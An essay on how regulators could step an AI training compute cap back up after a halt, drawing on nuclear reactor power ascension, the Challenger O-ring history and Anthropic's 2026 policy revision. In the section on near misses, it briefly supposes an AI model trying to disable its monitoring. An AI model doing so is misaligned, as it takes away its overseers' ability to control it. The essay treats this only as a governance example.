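The Quad Cities plant in Illinois has two boiling water reactors that started running in the early 1970s. In December 2001 the NRC allowed the plant's operator to raise their power by almost 18%. Unit 2 began running at the higher level in March 2002, and within a few months a plate had broken off its steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. Loose pieces of the dryer could jam valves in the plant's safety systems, although the dryer itself is not a safety system.

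The operator repaired the dryer and returned the reactor to the higher power. In 2003 the dryer in Unit 2 cracked again, and Unit 1's dryer lost a piece of metal too. Investigators found that steam rushing past the openings of side pipes produced sound that made the steam lines resonate, as a bottle does when you blow across its neck. The vibration wore out the metal.

In ordinary flow, pressure forces grow roughly with the square of the speed, so 18% more flow would mean about 39% more force. Resonance, however, can stay weak until the flow reaches a certain speed and then grow sharply. Three decades of operation at the old power had given little warning of it.

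For AI, this is a reason not to assume that a small step is safe. The increase at Quad Cities was 1.18x, far less than the 2x that counts as a small step in compute. The damage also took months to appear, so a few days of tests at the new power level could have missed it. The first repair addressed the broken part but not the cause, which is a good reason to require a developer to explain a failure before trying again.

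The NRC's later rules were stricter. When it approved a 20% power increase at Vermont Yankee in 2006, the operator had to stop at each 5% rise, measure vibration in the steam lines and send its evaluation to the NRC. It could not raise power further until 96 hours after the agency had confirmed receipt. Under the current Regulatory Guide 1.68, if such data suggest that the steam dryer might reach its structural limits, the operator has to reduce power and show that the dryer is strong enough before raising power again.

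### Who can release a hold?

At the 25%, 50% and 75% holds in the American guide, the operator's own staff review the results and decide whether to continue. NRC inspectors watch some of the tests and check a sample of the results. They can also read the procedures about 60 days in advance, but this does not count as approval.

At Vogtle, in Georgia, the NRC had to find that each new reactor met its acceptance criteria before fuel was loaded. After that, the operator, Southern Nuclear, could move to each next stage by sending the NRC a notice of completed tests. *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (Gleaves, 2024) sets out the sequence. The first notice allowed the reactor to go critical and run at up to 5% power, the second allowed tests up to full power, and the third allowed steady operation at 100%. The NRC did not have to reply to any of them.

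On 9 July 2023, Vogtle 3 shut down automatically during a test that simulated a sudden loss of demand at full power. Nineteen days later, in *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests*, Coleman (2023) told the NRC on Southern Nuclear's behalf that the power ascension tests had been successful. The short letter included no results. NRC inspectors could see them in other ways, but the permission depended on the operator's statement.

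In France, the nuclear regulator, ASNR, decides when to lift some of the holds. At Flamanville 3, a new reactor in Normandy, the operator EDF needed ASNR's approval to go above 25% of rated power and again above 80%. According to ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025), EDF applied on 21 January 2025 and supplied more information eight days later. EDF had to show that the system for monitoring and protecting the core was available and that physical tests on the core had given the expected results. ASNR also considered its own inspections and EDF's handling of earlier incidents before giving its approval on 31 January.

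EDF waited to use the approval. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* reports that the reactor went offline for checks in February. It passed 25% power in April and 80% in December, and reached full power on 14 December 2025, more than 15 months after its first chain reaction. ASNR judged that EDF had conducted the start-up tests well, but also recorded a significant number of safety events that year. Few came from faulty equipment, and most came from staff not following the operating rules, which a gate based only on tests of the reactor would have missed.

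| Plant | What ends the hold | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle | The operator's notice that tests are complete | Power rises |
| Vermont Yankee | 96 hours after the regulator has the data | Power rises |
| Flamanville 3 | The regulator's approval | Power stays where it is |

A stepwise restart should follow Flamanville's example, since a cap that rises by default puts the burden of proof on the authority. The American approach is easier to justify for reactors, because the NRC has examined the plant's behaviour at every level up to full power before the operator loads any fuel. Nobody can examine an AI model's behaviour that way before the model exists. But the authority would not have to control every pause. At Flamanville, the regulator controlled the two most important ones, and EDF managed the tests in between. In a large training run, the developer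 could review most checkpoints itself and need outside approval only to move to the next size.

### Japan's halted reactors

Japan's nuclear restart is the nearest precedent for bringing back a whole halted industry. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, the country shut down the rest of its fleet, and in 2013 it introduced stricter standards against earthquakes and tsunamis. Each reactor has to meet them before it can restart.

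By June 2026, only 15 of the 54 reactors had restarted (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026). Owners have permanently closed many of the others. The 15 are a little under half of the 33 that remain (The Japan News, *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy*, 2026).

The time each reactor took varied widely. Sendai 1, the first to return under the new standards, restarted in August 2015, about two years after its owner applied. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran the Fukushima plant, applied for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in September 2013. The regulator accepted its safety plans in 2017, but in 2021 it barred the plant from operating because of security failures, and it lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. The governor of the surrounding prefecture approved the restart in November 2025. The regulator rejected another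 reactor, Tsuruga 2, in 2024 because there might be an active fault beneath it.

TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in January 2026, after the reactor had been offline for 13 years and 10 months. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) reports that an incorrect setting had prevented a control-rod alarm from sounding a few days before the restart. TEPCO postponed the restart by a day to check the alarm system, and got the regulator's approval before withdrawing the rods on 21 January. Soha's *Vận hành một lò phản ứng có thể tăng lợi nhuận* (2026) describes a plan to raise power to about 50% over the next week and do safety checks before going higher.

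TEPCO soon fell behind that plan. The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* reports that another alarm went off while operators were withdrawing control rods, and TEPCO halted the reactor. It restarted on 9 February. A third problem followed on 12 March, when an alarm indicated a possible electrical leak. TEPCO traced the alarm to a damaged part connected to the generator. Commercial operation began on 16 April, after the regulator's final check. Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* (2026) puts the delay at about 50 days.

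Soha cites an estimate that running one reactor at the plant could add 100 billion yen to TEPCO's profits. If that is a yearly figure, the 50-day delay cost the company about 14 billion yen. TEPCO stopped anyway, but it had a damaged reputation and a regulator watching closely. An AI developer with idle chips and a rival close behind might be slower to stop.

The plant had stood idle for years, and the problems reported in 2026 all involved alarms, settings and electrical parts rather than the nuclear physics. An AI developer returning from a halt could have similar trouble with monitoring software and emergency stops that nobody has used at scale for a while. Its first run should therefore be small, even if the cap allows a larger one.

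Japan also separates permission to operate from the size of the plant. A restart of AI training could likewise set one compute cap for all developers and still require each to qualify before training up to it. A company with poor security would then wait, as TEPCO did, while others went ahead. Japan's experience suggests that this could keep some developers out for many years.

### Where reactors are easier

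Several reactor practices would work in an AI schedule with little change. Before each step, staff can predict the results and write down the criteria for passing and for stopping. They can also give someone the authority to pause the increases, and set an automatic stop just above the approved level. For AI, this stop could be a control in the data centre that ends a run once it exceeds its permitted FLOP.

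An AI model's abilities are much harder to predict than a reactor's behavior, because a larger model is a new system. A reactor at 75% power is the same reactor with the same fuel as at 50%, and physicists can calculate the difference from well-tested equations. Engineers therefore have good reason to suspect a fault when a reactor doesn't behave as predicted, whereas an unexpected result from a model may only mean that the forecasting method is poor.

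Rated power also gives reactor tests a fixed end point. Engineers have already analysed how the plant should behave at that power, and the tests confirm that it does. The schedule in the running example stops at 10^30 FLOP, but nobody has worked out how a model trained with that much compute would behave, so the last gate would be no easier than the first.

Operators can also undo a step. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, and staff can lower the power and try again. But the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and at Fukushima that heat melted the cores of reactors that had shut down as designed. Similarly, ending a training run does not remove the model's weights.

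## Do repeated approvals weaken the gates?

In a stepwise restart, the same people may have to approve one increase after another. If nothing goes badly wrong, they may start to treat small warning signs as normal, and might approve a result at the fifth gate that they would have rejected at the first. The best-known example comes from NASA's space shuttle programme, which lost Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986.

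### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. But on the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them, and damage later became common. The table is a count from the Commission's flight-by-flight list. The last column covers joints between segments, the type that failed on Challenger.

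| Flights | Boosters recovered | Eroded, sooty or overheated seals | At a joint between segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 (1981 to 1983) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 to 14 (1984) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 to 24 (January 1985 to January 1986) | 10 | 9 | 3 |

All 24 space shuttle flights before Challenger's last returned safely. After each incident, engineers looked for a cause and managers approved the next launch. In early 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted further damage because of that 5% margin. In April 1985 a ring on one flight lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup ring held.

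Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone had solved the problem or justified an exception. He waived it for each of the next six flights. In December his centre asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more, and on 23 January 1986 NASA's tracking system listed this one as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error. Challenger flew on 28 January with no waiver on record.

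The forecast for Challenger's launch was unusually cold. Managers looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights that had seal damage, and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found seal damage in the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C), far colder than on any earlier flight. Reviewers at an AI gate should likewise look at all the results together, including the good ones.

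### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this process the normalization of deviance. Each time something unexpected happened, engineers first treated it as a raised risk, then analysed it and redefined it as acceptable. They then judged the next incident by what they had already accepted. Vaughan concludes that NASA's managers made a mistake while following the rules, rather than knowingly risking lives. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged the engineers from stopping for long tests, and senior officials depended on what the engineers told them. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis linking cold to leaks had been cut to one page that did not mention temperature by the time it reached headquarters.

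Vaughan also writes that most launches had no booster damage and that the incidents seemed random. That fairly describes the first nine flights, but nine of the last ten flights before Challenger had damaged or overheated seals. By 1985 the warning was no longer weak, so habit probably explains more of the later decisions than mixed signals do.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's book on the case mostly persuasive but thinks it relies too heavily on the managers' compliance with procedure to defend them. He also notes that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than it appeared. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) reports that a memoir by Allan McDonald, a senior Thiokol manager, gives a somewhat different picture from Vaughan's.

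The Commission's documents support Meiksins on this point. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that a seal failure could kill people. In October a colleague began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the team working on the seals. The official standard had changed, but some of the people closest to the problem had not accepted the change. An authority should therefore hear directly from a developer's engineers as well as read the company's summary.

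A standard can loosen substantially without anyone approving a large change. Suppose each new model may break its instructions up to a tenth more often than the last approved one, starting from 2% of tasks. After ten 2x increases in compute, the permitted rate would be 5.2%. After three 10x increases, which raise compute by about the same total, it would be 2.7%. Smaller steps require more gates, and the standard can loosen at each one unless reviewers compare every model with the original limit.

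### What five passes in a row can show

Past passes provide some evidence, and a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives one way to measure it. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and all values of that chance are equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, five successes in five trials give a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the next trial succeeds. Even under the rule's assumptions, the chance of five more successes in a row is only 6/11, or 55%. For the shuttle, 24 safe flights gave a 1 in 26 chance of disaster on the next one. Feynman reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 and NASA's managers put it at about 1 in 100,000, a figure that no record of 24 flights could have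 justified.

Laplace's rule also requires the next trial to resemble the earlier ones, whereas each step in a restart is meant to produce a more capable system. A better comparison might be a bridge that has carried five lorries, each twice as heavy as the last. Suppose models become dangerous at one of the ten doublings between 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP, each equally likely. The first step then has a 10% chance of reaching the dangerous level. If the first five steps are safe, only five possibilities remain, and the sixth step has a 20% chance.

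| Assumption | Risk at the first step | Risk at the sixth, after five safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has the same unknown risk (Laplace) | 50% | 14% |
| The dangerous level is certainly in the range | 10% | 20% |
| The dangerous level has a 50% chance of being in the range | 5% | 7% |

In the last row, five safe steps reduce the chance of reaching the dangerous level anywhere in the rest of the schedule from 50% to 33%. That is reassuring, but the next step is slightly riskier than the first was.

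Near misses are even weaker evidence of safety. NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded an O-ring to only a third of the depth at which a test ring failed. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge would have no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Likewise, if an AI model tries to disable its monitoring and fails, that is not evidence of a safety margin.

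### Why the pressure is mostly upward

Chips are the most obvious source of pressure. Spread over five years, the $7 billion of hardware in xAI's Colossus costs nearly $120 million a month, whether or not the company passes the gate. The owner can use the chips to serve customers, but it bought them partly for larger training runs. It may also have to order the next batch before it knows whether the cap will rise. The shuttle programme had a similar problem because it depended on income from commercial satellite launches and needed frequent flights to earn it.

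After several approvals, people may also come to expect the next one, even if the rules formally require developers to prove safety. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers found errors in their charts, and some engineers later said they hadn't had the data to convince NASA. In practice, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, and because they couldn't, the earlier finding of acceptable risk stood.

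Reviewers' career incentives may also favor approval. A reviewer who approved the last step and now refuses a similar model has to explain what changed or admit that the earlier approval was wrong. A refusal immediately annoys companies and ministers, while a mistaken approval may do no visible harm for years.

Most developers held at the same cap would also want it to rise, though not those that needed time to catch up. Each would worry that its rivals were better prepared for the next increase, and governments would worry about other countries in the same way.

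### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

Worry about rivals has already weakened one commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

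Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) adds that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a statement in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The old policy had a binary trigger, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new one allows more flexible responses.

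In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, and many expected Anthropic to do nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. That prediction looks too pessimistic after November, when Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models. But Anthropic was free not to do either, and the old pledge was meant to remove that choice.

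NASA kept its rules but gradually changed what counted as meeting them, whereas Anthropic openly rewrote its rule and gave reasons, so critics could object at once. Anthropic's case is better evidence of competitive pressure than of the slow drift Vaughan describes. A cap that bound every developer would remove much of the basis for Anthropic's argument, though a government could still make it about a foreign rival.

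### A cap that never rises

The opposite failure is just as possible. An authority might keep rejecting good evidence because its staff expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay. It could do this by adding requirements, without announcing a permanent halt.

Suppose the first gate has ten tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, and every review adds two more. If the errors are independent, a safe model has a 60% chance of passing every test at the first gate and a 40% chance at the fifth. More tests also don't necessarily make the review better. The space shuttle had about 60 million parts, and Vaughan found that senior managers missed serious problems because of the volume of information about them.

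Vetoes have a similar effect. If five countries must all agree, and each has a 90% chance of accepting a safe step, the step passes 59% of the time. The chance of approving five safe steps in a row, with one vote on each, is 7%. A country could also use its veto to hold back a competitor or win unrelated concessions.

A stuck cap does harm beyond the loss of useful models. The overhang keeps growing, testers learn nothing about larger models, and countries that see no prospect of an increase have less reason to stay in the agreement. Long delays can be justified, as some of Japan's were when regulators found security failures at a nuclear plant. To help others tell justified delays from unjustified ones, the authority should state in each written refusal what result would have changed its decision. If the developer then produces that result and the authority asks for something else without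 new evidence of danger, the delay is no longer about safety.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Nobody has tried any remedy on a compute schedule. The shuttle's history provides some support for setting criteria in advance and bringing in new reviewers, but it also shows how both can fail. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of treating strikes by falling foam much as it had treated the damaged seals.

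Feynman describes how NASA relaxed its standard for turbine blades in the main engines. At first, two samples had to run without failure for twice the permitted time. After blades cracked at 1,375 seconds, NASA made that the limit, which removed the factor of two. Some then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke completely. A definition of failure fixed before the tests would have made these changes obvious. Drug trials and reactor start-ups already set criteria in advance, so the practice is workable, but that doesn't show how many accidents it prevents.

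Written rules are not enough if exceptions are easy. NASA required backups for critical systems but waived the requirement for the booster seals in March 1983, less than a week before a flight. At an AI gate, any exception should require a published reason and approval from outside the team that requested it. Fixed criteria also help keep the compute cap from getting stuck, as long as the authority may add a test only when a new danger appears.

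Permission to train at 4x10^27 FLOP could lapse after a year unless the authority renewed it, so ending it would not require proof of danger. But Mulloy's launch constraint on the space shuttle required a fresh justification before every flight, and waiving it became routine. Expiry would work better if renewal required new tests, though a shortage of testers could then shut down safe training. A short extension when the authority causes the delay would reduce that problem.

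Reviewers who did not approve the last step have no earlier decision to defend. After the Challenger disaster, two investigators who were not engineers charted every launch and found the link between cold and damage that NASA's specialists had missed. This is only modest evidence, because the investigators had hindsight. NASA already had outsiders who aggressively criticised its engineers' analyses, but those outsiders relied on the engineers for information. New reviewers therefore need the raw results and enough time to do their own analysis. Replacing half the reviewers at each gate would keep some experience on the panel.

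**Raising the cap could require more votes than lowering it.** The case for this is mostly arithmetic. The next table is based on five hypothetical reviewers who decide independently, each with a 90% chance of approving a safe step and a 30% chance of approving a dangerous one.

| Votes needed to raise the cap | Safe step passes | Dangerous step passes | Five safe steps pass in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
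| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% | 96% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% | 65% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 7% |

Requiring four votes to raise the cap and three to lower it looks like a reasonable compromise. Real reviewers would read the same reports and often make the same mistakes, so the protection would be weaker than the table suggests. Reviewers should also vote individually. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers left the conference call, overruled their engineers and came back in favour of launching. People at the other sites didn't know the engineers still objected.

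With **a stated end point**, such as 10^29 FLOP, five successful steps don't become an argument for a sixth, and companies know how much computing power is worth buying. Reactors have a rated power and trials in healthy volunteers have a maximum exposure, but nobody seems to have measured how well such limits hold up under pressure to raise them. They can be raised, as the power increase at Quad Cities showed. The end point should be a level of compute rather than a date, because a cap that expired would release any overhang at once. Going beyond it should require a new agreement between the participating countries rather than another vote by the authority.
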